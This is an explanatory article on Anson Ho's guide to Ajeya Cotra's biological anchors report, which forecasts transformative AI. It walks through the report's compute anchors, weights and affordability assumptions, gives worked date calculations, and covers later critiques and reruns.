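# Anson Ho's "Grokking 'Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors'": the framework explained, its key assumptions and the criticisms

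## What is Ho's post, and what question does the report behind it ask?

"Biological anchors" is a method for forecasting when artificial intelligence will become powerful enough to transform the world economy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) used the human brain and its evolution as reference points to estimate how much computation it would take to train a model that capable. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much computation, and her median estimate was about 2050. She wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on the dangers of advanced AI, among other things. The report is long, technical and still a draft.

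Anson Ho wrote *Grokking "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors"*, a short visual guide to Cotra's report, for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. ("To grok" is programmers' slang for understanding something thoroughly.) Ho posted it on 6 June 2022 to the EA Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, and it is also on Epoch's site. Cotra gave him detailed feedback, so she had a chance to object to his paraphrases.

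### What the post is for

Ho thought people were using the report without having read it. He had heard that its results were informing work in AI governance, and he believed it had shaped the views of many AI safety researchers, though his evidence is anecdotal. He puts its length at over 200 pages with appendices. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives 169 pages, presumably without them. Ho guessed that few people had finished the report or knew what the forecast assumes.

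Other people had already tried to fix this. Alexander's review came out in February 2022, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, had written a layperson's version, Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, the year before. Ho calls his own post "yet another summary", but he adds diagrams. One large diagram shows the whole forecast, with the estimate of required computation on the left and the estimate of what people can afford on the right, which combine to give a probability for each year. Smaller diagrams break down the biological hypotheses. Green boxes are inputs, red boxes are assumptions or limitations, and blue boxes are everything else. Many of the boxes link to the matching passage in Cotra's report, so a reader who doubts an assumption can check how she defends it. Ho made the diagrams in Google Slides, rather clunkily by his own account, and asked readers to suggest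 better software.

### The report behind it

Cotra worked on the report from roughly May 2019 to July 2020, according to her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022). ("Timelines" are forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive.) She began three months after OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 and finished a month after it released GPT-3. She posted the draft on LessWrong in September 2020.

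The report comes as four Google documents. Part 1 contains an overview, definitions, and an estimate of how much computation a sufficiently capable model would perform while running. Part 2 covers how much training data such a model needs. In Part 3 Cotra explains her six biological hypotheses and combines them, and in Part 4 she estimates dates from the result and answers objections. Readers can put their own numbers into a Python notebook and a spreadsheet. In the LessWrong announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the estimates were "very much in flux" and asked people not to share the key graphics on Facebook or Twitter, because the conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

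Cotra explained why a grant-maker would want such a forecast in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research. Open Philanthropy mostly needed to know whether there was a plausible case, with a probability in the tens of percent, that AI could transform the world within 10 to 20 years. Karnofsky had already guessed in 2016 that the chance was at least 10% within 20 years. If that held up, it made sense to put more money into AI risk and to spend it on more specific bets, because people could already name the institutions that would matter, and perhaps even the model architectures. If she had found no plausible story for the next 30 years, she would have leaned towards slower work, such as programmes for high school students. The decision therefore depended mostly on the early part of the distribution, and less on the widely quoted median.

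### What counts as transformative

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra defines this more precisely as making the economy grow about ten times faster. She told Filan that the world economy now doubles roughly every 25 years and would double every two and a half with TAI. At that rate, it would double ten times in 25 years and become about a thousand times larger.

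Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, a companion report by one of Cotra's colleagues, gives her definition as growth in gross world product (the combined output of all countries) of about 20–30% a year. This doesn't quite match the other version, because doubling in two and a half years takes growth of about 32% a year.

The mismatch probably doesn't matter. Ho's impression, given in a footnote, is that "the heavy lifting assumption-wise is done by the bioanchors", and that Cotra would likely have picked the same anchors under a somewhat different definition of TAI. He doesn't argue for this suspicion, but there is some support for it elsewhere. Karnofsky's summary is about AI that can automate the work behind scientific and technological progress, and Alexander mostly writes "human-level AI", yet both explain the same forecast. Cotra's remarks to Filan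 also give a rough idea of how little the exact wording matters. She thought a transformative model could be a little less capable than a human brain, and would reduce the model's size by perhaps one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) to account for that. This adjustment is small compared with the range of her estimates of the computation needed to train one, which span about 22 orders of magnitude.

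Cotra's definition deliberately leaves open what form the software takes. But nobody can estimate the cost of software without specifying its form, so she based the forecast on a stand-in, the transformative model. This is a single trained model that would have the required effect if many copies ran at once. She compared it to a version of GPT-3 that was general-purpose enough to have that effect and was used everywhere. It would be like a remote office worker who is trained once, at enormous cost, and whom every firm in the world can then copy.

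### The question, and why it is a narrow one

Cotra asks in which year the computation needed to train such a model might "become attainable for an AI development project", a question Ho quotes. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, restates this as a question about the probability for any given year, and Cotra's answer takes that form.

This question is narrower than "when will TAI arrive?". It covers only one route to TAI, a single huge training run. TAI might instead come from a collection of specialised models, perhaps with some hand-written programming, and Cotra told Filan that this could happen before anyone can train a single model that is transformative by itself. The question also considers only one resource, computation. A project might be able to pay for the computation but lack the data or simulated environments needed to train the model, and then TAI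 would come later than the forecast.

Ho says one could see the answer as a "soft upper bound" on when TAI arrives. He calls training one giant model an "unusually brute-force approach". TAI comes when that approach becomes affordable, or sooner if somebody finds a cheaper one. Ho doesn't explain "soft", but the missing data and environments would account for it, because a shortage of either could delay TAI past the bound.

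Later readers were confused about whether the report's timeline is an upper bound or a central estimate. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra thought that a gradual transformation by many interacting systems might well be more likely than the single training run. She treated the single run as a useful upper bound, then gave reasons why it might be a lower bound, and settled on using it as a central estimate. A median of 2050 means even odds of TAI by then if it is a central estimate, but at least even odds, and probably better, if it is an upper bound. Karnofsky takes the upper-bound reading in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he defends the method as useful while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of it. Cotra told Filan that the error from using the single run as a stand-in is considerable but smaller than the uncertainty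 inside the model. That uncertainty spans 22 orders of magnitude, so the error could still be very large.

### Counting computation

"Compute" is the field's word for computation as a resource. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication.

FLOP/s is a speed, the number of such operations per second. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, however long that takes and however many machines share the work. Ten cashiers working for one day do as much arithmetic as one cashier working for ten days. The abbreviations FLOP and FLOP/s look almost identical, and people often confuse them.

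Ho says that training PaLM, Google's large language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Astral Codex Ten mentions a Japanese supercomputer that runs at 10^17 FLOP/s. At full speed, that machine would need 25 million seconds, or a little over nine months, to train PaLM.

### One question becomes two

Cotra then splits the problem into two questions. The first is how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms and architectures of 2020. The second is how likely it is that somebody can afford that much compute in a particular year.

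The date in the first question is there for a reason. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations, so "how much compute does it take?" has no fixed answer. Cotra freezes the methods at 2020, estimates the requirement once, and moves all later improvement over to the affordability side. A transformative model then comes within reach in the first year in which

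money spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain since 2020 ≥ 2020 training compute requirement

The left side grows over time because projects spend more, chips get cheaper, and algorithms improve. The right side stays fixed, but Cotra is so unsure of its value that she uses a probability distribution instead of a single number. Astral Codex Ten puts the 2020 price at about one dollar for 10^17 FLOP. At that price, PaLM's training run would have cost around $25 million, and a model that needed a million times as much compute would have cost $25 trillion, about what the United States economy produced in 2022.

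Ho considers the affordability question easier because there are trends to extrapolate, though he adds in a footnote that trends can fail, for example if Moore's law (the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip) ends. He finds the requirement question harder. Nobody has trained a transformative model, so there is no track record to extend. Cotra turned to the one working example of general intelligence, the human brain, and asked how much compute went into "training" it. Because that could mean several things, she developed six hypotheses, which are the biological anchors of the title.

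### Why compute, of all things?

The whole framework depends on the assumption that compute is the main bottleneck to AI progress. Ho calls this "very plausible" and gives several reasons.

One piece of evidence is historical. Many of the methods that succeeded in the deep learning era were decades old and became competitive only when researchers got more compute. The standard example is convolutional neural networks, which process images. Researchers had them by the late 1980s, but they took over image recognition only after 2012. *AI and Compute*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, makes much the same observation that the newest top model usually involves no conceptual advance, only a larger network and more powerful machines. Ho also points to scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves predictably as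 its training compute grows. These are probably his best evidence because they tie compute directly to results, though a smooth curve on a test of next-word prediction doesn't show what a model must be able to do to transform an economy.

Ho also writes that compute has grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010, and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of only 44 since 2012. These periods differ in length, so yearly rates are easier to compare. The 44 comes from a study of image recognition systems between 2012 and 2019, and works out to a factor of about 1.7 a year. Compute grew by a factor of nearly 7 a year over the twelve years to 2022. At the pace in the study, algorithmic efficiency would have grown by a factor of roughly 650 in twelve years, and the factor for compute would still be more than ten million times larger.

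The gap is real but weaker evidence than it looks. Compute may have grown faster simply because anyone with money can buy more of it, and fast growth in an input doesn't show that the input was limiting progress. The figure of 44 also covers only one task, and Cotra suspected that, if anything, it overstated algorithmic progress. In a passage of her report that a reader quoted under the LessWrong copy of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she argued that large groups of researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, which nobody can do for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. She therefore assumed slower progress, about 30% a year, whereas Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) puts the real figure at 200%.

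Ho's remaining reason is convenience, because compute has a standard unit and "data" and "algorithms" don't. That is a fine reason to build a model around compute, and Ho rightly doesn't treat it as evidence that compute matters most.

A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* argued that someone who rejects the premise can still use the model. Someone who thinks data is the true bottleneck can set the 2020 requirement much higher and replace the algorithmic trend with the trend in data collection. This works, but the numbers no longer come from the anchors, and the commenter conceded that the outputs get more boring.

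### How much of the post is criticism

Nearly all of Ho's post explains what Cotra did, and he passes on weaknesses she had named herself, such as unforeseen bottlenecks like regulation. Near the end, he briefly lists three doubts of his own. He asks whether compute is really the main driver of AI, even a decade out, whether biological anchors are a valid way to work out the compute requirement, and how far anyone should trust a model that ignores new computing paradigms and outside events that could hamper development. He leaves all three questions unanswered. He also advises caution about extrapolating trends for more than several years, because Epoch had found that a well-known OpenAI analysis overstated the growth of compute. A few footnotes add qualifications or point to critics, but he doesn't recalculate anything or propose a different date. He closes warmly, calling the report "one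 of the first serious attempts" at a concrete framework for forecasting TAI, with "tons of questions" still open.

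## How does the framework get from the human brain to an amount of training compute?

All six anchors depend on how fast a human brain computes, and Cotra told Filan that this was the most important number in her model. She took it from a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. The estimate starts from synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 of them, and each fires between once every ten seconds and twice a second. If one firing counts as about one FLOP, then 10^15 synapses firing once a second perform 10^15 FLOP/s, which is the central estimate. Carlsmith's range, according to Astral Codex Ten, runs from 10^13 to 10^17.

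This leaves out any complicated processes inside neurons. But synapses outnumber neurons about a thousand to one, so those processes would dominate the total only if each neuron did more than a thousand times as much computation internally as a synapse does. People who object to the estimate mostly feel that such an impressive organ must do more computation than this. Carlsmith talked to experts and examined many possible sources of extra computation, and he found most of them not too plausible. Cotra was happy to use his conclusions but told Filan that "your mileage will vary a ton".

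To estimate how much a transformative model would compute if it ran at human speed, Cotra compared human inventions with their natural counterparts. Eyes still beat cameras on resolution, size and manufacturing cost, because evolution had far longer to work on them. Other comparisons depend on the measure used. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves but cost much more to make. She guessed that human designs are a couple of orders of magnitude worse than nature's, then reduced the penalty to a factor of ten because a transformative model needn't do everything a person can. With that penalty, the model would run at about 10^16 FLOP/s.

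According to Ho, Cotra then takes three steps for each anchor. She makes an estimate from biology, adjusts it using intuition and evidence from machine learning, and decides how much weight to give it. Keeping these steps separate helps because Ho combines two of them for the lifetime anchor.

### One lifetime, or all of evolution

The lifetime anchor estimates training compute as the amount of computation a human brain does between infancy and peak productivity. That period lasts about a billion seconds (32 years), so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would use 10^24 FLOP. This is a very low estimate, since PaLM was trained with two and a half times as much compute and didn't transform the economy.

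Cotra thought the raw figure was much too low and multiplied it by about a thousand, "somewhat arbitrarily". Existing models need far more experience than people do. GPT-3 trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, on about 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also start with useful expectations from evolution, for example about faces or language. She also thought a lifetime of learning was more like the cost of manufacturing something than of running it, and human technology's manufacturing costs are especially bad, three to five orders of magnitude worse than nature's.

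This gives a median of 10^27 FLOP. She then adjusted the distribution because companies could already afford some of the amounts it covered. Training AlphaStar had used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. If that were enough for a transformative model, somebody would probably have built one. She therefore ruled out everything below 10^23 FLOP and lowered the probability of amounts between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller reductions towards the top of that range. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and moved its median to 10^28.

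Ho gives the correct final median but misdescribes how Cotra reaches it. He writes that plugging in the brain's FLOP/s suggests about 10^27, but it actually gives 10^24, and his 10^27 already includes the thousandfold adjustment. He then says 10^27 is too low partly because human inventions are inefficient compared with nature, but Cotra had already used that as one of her reasons for going up to 10^27. She raises 10^27 to 10^28 only because of what companies could already afford.

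For the evolution anchor, Cotra adds up the computation in every animal nervous system since the first neurons. Most of the sum concerns worms. About 10^21 nematodes are alive at any moment, and at about 10^4 FLOP/s each they perform 10^25 FLOP every second. Seven billion humans perform about 7 × 10^24, slightly less. Humans have been numerous only very recently, while tiny animals have probably always been common, so she treats the average ancestor as a nematode:

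10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) gives the same calculation, and Ho's figure of 10^21 ancestors is consistent with it. Astral Codex Ten uses 10^20 animals at 10^5 FLOP/s. These factors differ from those in Cotra's text, but their product is the same. The report dates the first neurons to 600 million years ago, while Cotra told Filan 1.2 billion, but a factor of two matters little in an estimate this rough.

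Researchers could surely improve on evolution, such as by using smaller populations and testing directly for the abilities they want. Cotra agreed but left the median at 10^41. She admitted this was an "easy fudge" to make up for what she may have undercounted elsewhere, for example by ignoring whatever came before true neurons. She did skew the distribution towards lower amounts.

Ho illustrates the gap between the evolution and lifetime anchors with a tree of life. The evolution anchor covers every branch with neurons, while the lifetime anchor covers 32 years of one human life, which is too small to see on the tree. Their raw compute counts differ by 17 orders of magnitude.

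### Subjective seconds and horizons

The three neural network anchors carry most of the weight. Here Cotra assumes a model of roughly brain size and works out how much it would cost to train if today's patterns continued. Her formula is:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F, the 10^16 from above, is the computation the model does per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. Ho quotes Cotra's example of a model that runs at 1,000 times the brain's FLOP/s but also reads 1,000 times as fast, so it does the same amount of computation per subjective second as a brain.

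P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Cotra estimated P at about 3 × 10^14, close to the number of synapses in a human brain, based on how much computation existing networks do per parameter. K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train a model with P parameters. With α at about 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many data points.

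H is the effective horizon length, which is how much data, in subjective seconds, the model must process before one can tell whether a change to it helped or hurt. It is in effect the length of one data point. In the examples Cotra gave Filan, a language model gets feedback after each word it predicts, while a StarCraft program gets it after a ten-minute game. A student might spend an hour on a maths problem before looking up the answer, and an animal lives for years before the result, which is whether it reproduced. If everything else stays the same, training with a horizon a thousand times longer takes a thousand times as much compute.

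A long horizon is different from noisy feedback. A model can average out noisy feedback by processing many examples in parallel, but if feedback comes only at the end of a ten-minute game, the model has to play for ten minutes to get it, unless someone invents intermediate rewards. Cotra also thought it was wrong to assume that horizons would stay the same. Systems that played Atari games in 2015 had horizons of about seven seconds, and by 2020 those that played the complex video games StarCraft and Dota had horizons of five to ten minutes.

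She had no single value for H, so she divided the possible values into three ranges. Within each range she used a log-uniform distribution, which makes every factor of ten equally likely. The median of a range from 1 to 1,000 seconds is therefore about 32 seconds rather than 500.

Astral Codex Ten rounds everything in the formula except the horizon to 10^30 FLOP. The rest is multiplication:

- The short horizon runs from 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds. The middle is 32 seconds, which gives about 3 × 10^31 FLOP.
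- The medium horizon runs from 1,000 to a million. The middle is about nine hours, which gives 3 × 10^34.
- The long horizon runs from a million to a billion. The middle is about a year, which gives 3 × 10^37.

Ho gives short, medium and long medians of 10^32, 3 × 10^34 and 10^37. He matches the medium figure and is within a factor of about three on the other two. Cotra's report gives 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 10^38. Her short and long figures are also off by a factor of about three, but in the opposite direction, so they differ from Ho's by a factor of ten. Ho doesn't say where his numbers come from.

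Alexander's figures are 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36. He describes the horizons as a few minutes, a few hours and a few years, but his totals correspond to one second, a thousand seconds and a million seconds, the bottom of each range. This makes his compute estimates look one to two orders of magnitude lower than the report's.

Cotra's text also mistakenly starts the long range at about nine hours. The stated median of one year only works if the range starts at a million seconds, as Ho has it. The 10^30 figure is also approximate. In a worked example about learning video games, Cotra sets K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, and with those values the formula gives about 6 × 10^30 per subjective second of horizon, whereas her medium-horizon median implies 10^30. She computes her medians from whole distributions, so they needn't match a calculation from single values, and a factor of six is small compared with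 the disagreement about horizons.

### How long a horizon does a transformative model need?

Cotra called this her biggest source of uncertainty. Her case for a long horizon starts from how slowly models learn. A model that could replace workers across the economy, or speed up research by itself, would have to pick up new skills about as fast as people do. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts a model a little after each batch of data, and its need for data hadn't fallen dramatically in decades of use. She therefore expected researchers to need meta-learning, which means training a model until it develops its own, faster way to learn. This would require a long horizon, because comparing how well two models learn means giving them time to learn something. Evolution presumably did something similar with animals, over generations that lasted months or years.

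Human trainers could get around this by giving a model early feedback, much as adults praise a child's homework and tooth-brushing instead of waiting thirty years to see how the child turns out. Many long tasks also break down into short ones. In an example from Cold Takes, a model that learns to write a good next sentence can then write a whole essay by doing so repeatedly. And a model may not need to be good at the long-term parts of a task. OpenAI's Dota bot had a horizon of about two minutes in a game that takes about twenty, but it beat people because it fought so well that mediocre strategy was enough.

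In practice, training would probably mix horizons, and the average horizon would depend heavily on the mixture. Cotra tried a simple model of skills with horizons from one second to 32 years, in which a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Nobody knew what the share should be, or whether skills divide up this way.

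Cotra began the project leaning towards long horizons and ended up very unsure. Karnofsky reports in Cold Takes that technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis, and he thinks it tends to overestimate the compute required. Later experiments lend the formula some support. According to *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, compute requirements in reinforcement learning (training by reward) follow a power law in model size, with a similar exponent, and the multiplier varies a lot between environments. So horizon length may well matter as much as Cotra thought, but the experiments don't show which horizon a transformative model needs.

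### The genome as a parameter count

The genome anchor uses the same formula with far fewer parameters. Evolution searched through genomes, which are compact instructions for growing a brain, rather than through all possible large brains, and perhaps researchers could do the same. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, so Cotra sets the number of parameters at 7.5 × 10^8, one per byte. She keeps the 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and uses only long horizons, from one year to 32, with a middle value of about five. Ho explains that there is no short-horizon version because a genome gets very little feedback about its fitness, and only over a long time.

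With one data point per parameter, a rule of thumb Cotra uses elsewhere in the report, the sum is:

7.5 × 10^8 data points × 1.7 × 10^8 seconds × 10^16 FLOP per second ≈ 10^33 FLOP

Ho and Alexander both put the genome anchor at 10^33 FLOP, while Cotra's text gives 3 × 10^33. Alexander finds this anchor even stranger than the evolution anchor, which counts the computation done by worms. He points out that the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than ours, and that much of the human genome is for other parts of the body, such as the kidneys. Cotra conceded in a footnote that a more careful version would ask what fraction of the genome matters for the brain.

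### Medians and weights

The table gives each anchor's median in FLOP and its weights in Cotra's report and Ho's post. Alexander's weights are the same as Cotra's.

| Anchor | Cotra's median | Ho's median | Astral Codex Ten | Cotra's weight | Ho's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 10^28 | 10^24 (unadjusted) | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 10^32 | 10^30 | 20% | 15% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10^33 | 10^33 | 10% | 10% |
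| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^34 | 10^33 | 30% | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 10^37 | 10^36 | 15% | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10^41 | 10^41 | 10% | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | – | – | 10% | 10% |

Ho swaps Cotra's weights for the short and long horizons. Cotra gives a total of 35% for the three hypotheses that require the least compute (lifetime, short horizon and genome), which is only possible if the short horizon gets 20%. The error is easy to miss because Ho's weights for the neural network anchors still add up to 65%. It makes Cotra seem to expect somewhat higher compute requirements than she did.

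Cotra told Filan that choosing the weights was the "most subjective and fraught part" of the exercise, and that most of the criticism she had received was about them. She put the most weight on the medium horizon because it seemed plausible that the tricks for shortening horizons would partly work, bringing a horizon of months down to hours or days.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor less weight because models had consistently needed more examples than people to learn a task, and she saw no convincing explanation of how that would change quickly. Her correction for the compute that companies could already afford lowered its weight further. If a few hundred million dollars could buy a transformative model, AI companies and their suppliers would have been vastly underpriced in 2020.

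Cotra's doubts about the genome anchor were partly about engineering. Existing networks did between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they ran, and a genome-like model would have to do millions. Nobody knew how to build one, or whether the usual training methods would work on it. She also tried the idea on mice, whose genome is about the same size as ours. If the anchor were right, training a model to pick up new video games as quickly as a person does should have cost between two and three million dollars. Researchers had tried and failed to build such models, which she took as substantial evidence against the anchor. She still gave it a 10% weight because she found the genome somewhat plausible as a guide to how much of an ordinary network's training has to be long-horizon. Ho writes that she updated this anchor "towards requiring more FLOP", but in her report the doubts mostly lower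 its weight, and the correction for affordable amounts of compute barely changes its distribution.

The last 10% covers the possibility that even evolution's 10^41 FLOP wouldn't be enough with 2020 methods. Cotra could imagine someone defending 25%, but not 50%. She estimates that AlphaStar's training run used less computation than animal nervous systems perform in one second. If machine learning were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

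## How does an amount of compute become a date, and which assumptions move it most?

Cotra turned the anchors into dates by forecasting how fast algorithms improve, how fast computation gets cheaper, and how much somebody will pay for one training run. In his post for Epoch AI, Ho summarizes each forecast in a line or two, giving a rate of growth and a limit. Some of the limits affect the dates as much as the rates do.

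### The three inputs

Ho reports that Cotra assumes algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years in her forecast, although her main evidence showed faster progress. In the image recognition study behind the factor of 44, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, halved every 16 months. Over two decades, programs for solving a standard set of optimisation problems doubled in speed every 13 months on fixed hardware. Her adviser Paul Christiano read an older survey of six fields as showing halving times of 13 to 36 months.

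She then used her judgment to lengthen these times. Besides her worry about narrow benchmarks, she thought a transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and motor control before the total compute needed to train it halved. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, she admits there is "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment, and says she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She settled on halving times of two years for the medium horizon, long horizon and evolution anchors, three for the short horizon and genome anchors, and three and a half for the lifetime anchor. She also capped the total improvement at a factor of between 100 and 100,000, depending on the anchor. Ho mentions the cap but doesn't give the figures.

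Cotra assumes that the price of compute halves every two and a half years. This was optimistic in 2020, when the recent pace had been more like three to four years, according to Astral Codex Ten. Cotra expected a return to the older, faster trend. Her reasons, collected in Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, include a new Nvidia chip, a one-off gain from specialising chips for deep learning, and later technologies such as optical computing. This partly conflicts with Ho's complaint that the report ignores new paradigms, for which he also gives optical computing as an example. Cotra doesn't model a sudden switch, but she does rely on new technologies to keep the price trend going.

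Ho says the price of compute levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude. At the forecast pace, that fall takes about 50 years, so the limit affects only dates from the 2070s on. Cotra considered her price forecasts the least robust numbers in the report, especially those for after 2040.

Cotra assumed that the largest training run in 2025 would cost $1 billion. AlphaStar had cost around $1 million, so this meant a very fast scale-up, which she expected to slow afterwards. From 2025, spending doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, and then grows only as fast as that economy, at about 3% a year. Cotra defended the cap by pointing to megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project, which took about 0.5% of US GDP at its height. According to Hadshar, Cotra based the doubling time on estimates of what companies would pay for a whole AI project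 and what share would go to the final training run. Hadshar lists the doubling time as 2.5 years instead of two, presumably because growth slows as spending nears the cap.

### A simplified example

As an illustration, suppose a transformative model needs exactly 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is the median of the medium-horizon anchor. Cotra's model uses probability distributions instead of single values.

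One dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020. The price halves twice by 2025, so a dollar then buys 4 × 10^17. If algorithms double in efficiency every two and a half years, they also improve fourfold by 2025. In terms of 2020 methods, a billion-dollar training run is then worth:

10^9 dollars × 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar × 4 = 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP

This falls short by a factor of about 19 million, or 7.3 orders of magnitude. Growth in spending adds 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, and falling compute prices and better algorithms add 0.12 each, for a total of 0.39. At that rate, the gap closes in a little under 19 years, in about 2044. Spending reaches 1% of US GDP, roughly $400 billion, in about 2042, but this delays the date by less than a year.

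If algorithms instead improve threefold a year from 2020, the rate that Astral Codex Ten gave in 2026 for actual progress, and nothing else changes, they are 243 times better by 2025 rather than four times. The remaining gap is 5.5 orders of magnitude and closes by 0.75 orders of magnitude a year, which gives a date of about 2032. Changing this one input makes the date about twelve years earlier.

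But that rerun ignores Cotra's ceiling on algorithmic progress. She caps the total gain at a factor of 1,000 for the medium horizon, and threefold annual progress reaches that cap in 2026. Any further progress has to come from cheaper chips and bigger budgets, so the date goes back to about 2043. With the ceiling in place, no rate of algorithmic progress could bring the date much before 2043. Someone who changed only the halving time would wrongly conclude that algorithms hardly matter.

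The next table repeats the calculation for each anchor's median, using Cotra's own halving times, ceilings and spending cap.

| Anchor | 2020 requirement (FLOP) | Requirement halves every | Largest total gain | Simplified date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100 | 2028 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 3 years | 100 | 2035 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000 | 2042 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000 | 2044 |
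| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000 | 2063 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000 | 2078 |

The long gap after 2044 arises partly because growth falls from about 0.39 orders of magnitude a year to 0.13 once spending and algorithmic progress reach their limits. The evolution date is also sensitive to the limit on FLOP per dollar. It uses the limit in Cotra's spreadsheet, 10^24, which is slightly more than six orders of magnitude above the 2025 value. If the limit is exactly six orders of magnitude above, as in Ho's summary, the date moves past 2100.

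### The forecast

Running the full distributions gives a probability of about 8% that the compute is affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The probability reaches 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052. Cotra rounded this median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The median is later than the example's 2044 because 35% of her weight is on the long horizon anchor, the evolution anchor, and the possibility that no anchor is high enough.

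According to Ho, Cotra argued that the curve is too high for early dates, because unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation could slow progress, and too low for late dates, because by then researchers will probably have found a route to TAI other than scaling up 2020 methods. Both corrections would narrow the distribution. Yet she told Filan that her own distribution was somewhat wider than the model's, because the model itself might be wrong. These statements are hard to reconcile unless she gave more weight to the chance that the model is wrong.

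Filan also pointed out that a training run takes time even once someone can afford the compute. A computer that does 10^20 FLOP/s would need about 300 years for 10^30 FLOP. Cotra answered that training can happen largely in parallel. With 100 million data points, for example, it often works best to process 100,000 at a time and make only 1,000 updates in sequence. She thought this would probably work for the low and middle anchors but was unsure about evolution and the longest horizons, where each data point takes a long time. Including the delay might therefore make the late dates even later, but she hadn't looked into it much because she cared more about the early ones.

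### What happens when people change the inputs

Cotra first checked the forecast by giving all the anchors equal weight. She told Filan that the result "didn't look super duper different". Giving equal weight to the three neural network anchors and none to the others also made little difference. But when Filan asked about the early part of the distribution, she corrected herself, saying that the median and the probability within 30 years were similar, while the probabilities within five and ten years were quite different. This is to be expected, because equal weights raise the lifetime anchor from 5% to about 17%, and that anchor becomes affordable almost at once. This sensitivity is awkward because Open Philanthropy's decisions depended mostly on the next 10 to 20 years.

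Alexander changed more in his 2022 review for Astral Codex Ten. He dropped the genome anchor and weighted the other five at 20% each. He lowered the spending cap to 0.1% of GDP and assumed economic growth to 2%. He also assumed that compute prices would halve more slowly, every three and a half years, and that compute requirements would halve faster, every year and a half. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, which he took as a sign that the changes "don't really do much".

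That reading may be wrong, because his changes move the date in opposite directions and the modest total could be the result of large effects that partly cancel. More weight on the lifetime anchor and faster algorithms bring the date forward, while smaller budgets and slower chips push it back.

Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety, reran the model later in 2022 with changes that mostly moved its forecast in one direction. He published an aggressive version, a best guess, and a version closer to his overall view, which also allowed for factors outside the model, such as wars and pandemics.

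| Input or result | Cotra | Hobbhahn, aggressive | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, own view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency doubles every | 2–3.5 years | 1–1.3 years | 1.3–1.6 years | 1.3–1.6 years |
| FLOP per dollar doubles every | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 3 years |
| Model's FLOP/s relative to a brain's | 10 times | 0.1 times | 0.3 times | 0.6 times |
| Weight on lifetime and short horizon | 25% | 56% | 34% | 40% |
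| Weight on genome and evolution | 20% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Median | 2052 | 2032 | 2036 | 2041 |
| 75% probability by | 2085 | 2038 | 2052 | 2058 |

Hobbhahn thought that language models were improving faster than image classifiers had, and that Cotra's evidence missed gains from better software for running AI chips. He argued for a smaller model because brains have to learn from little data and might not need to be as large if they had more. Cotra assumes that the number of parameters is proportional to the computation per subjective second, so the training requirement for the neural network anchors grows roughly as the 1.8th power of that computation. Reducing the model's computation from ten times a brain's to 0.3 times therefore cuts the requirement by about 2.7 orders of magnitude, nearly as much as moving from the medium horizon to the short one.

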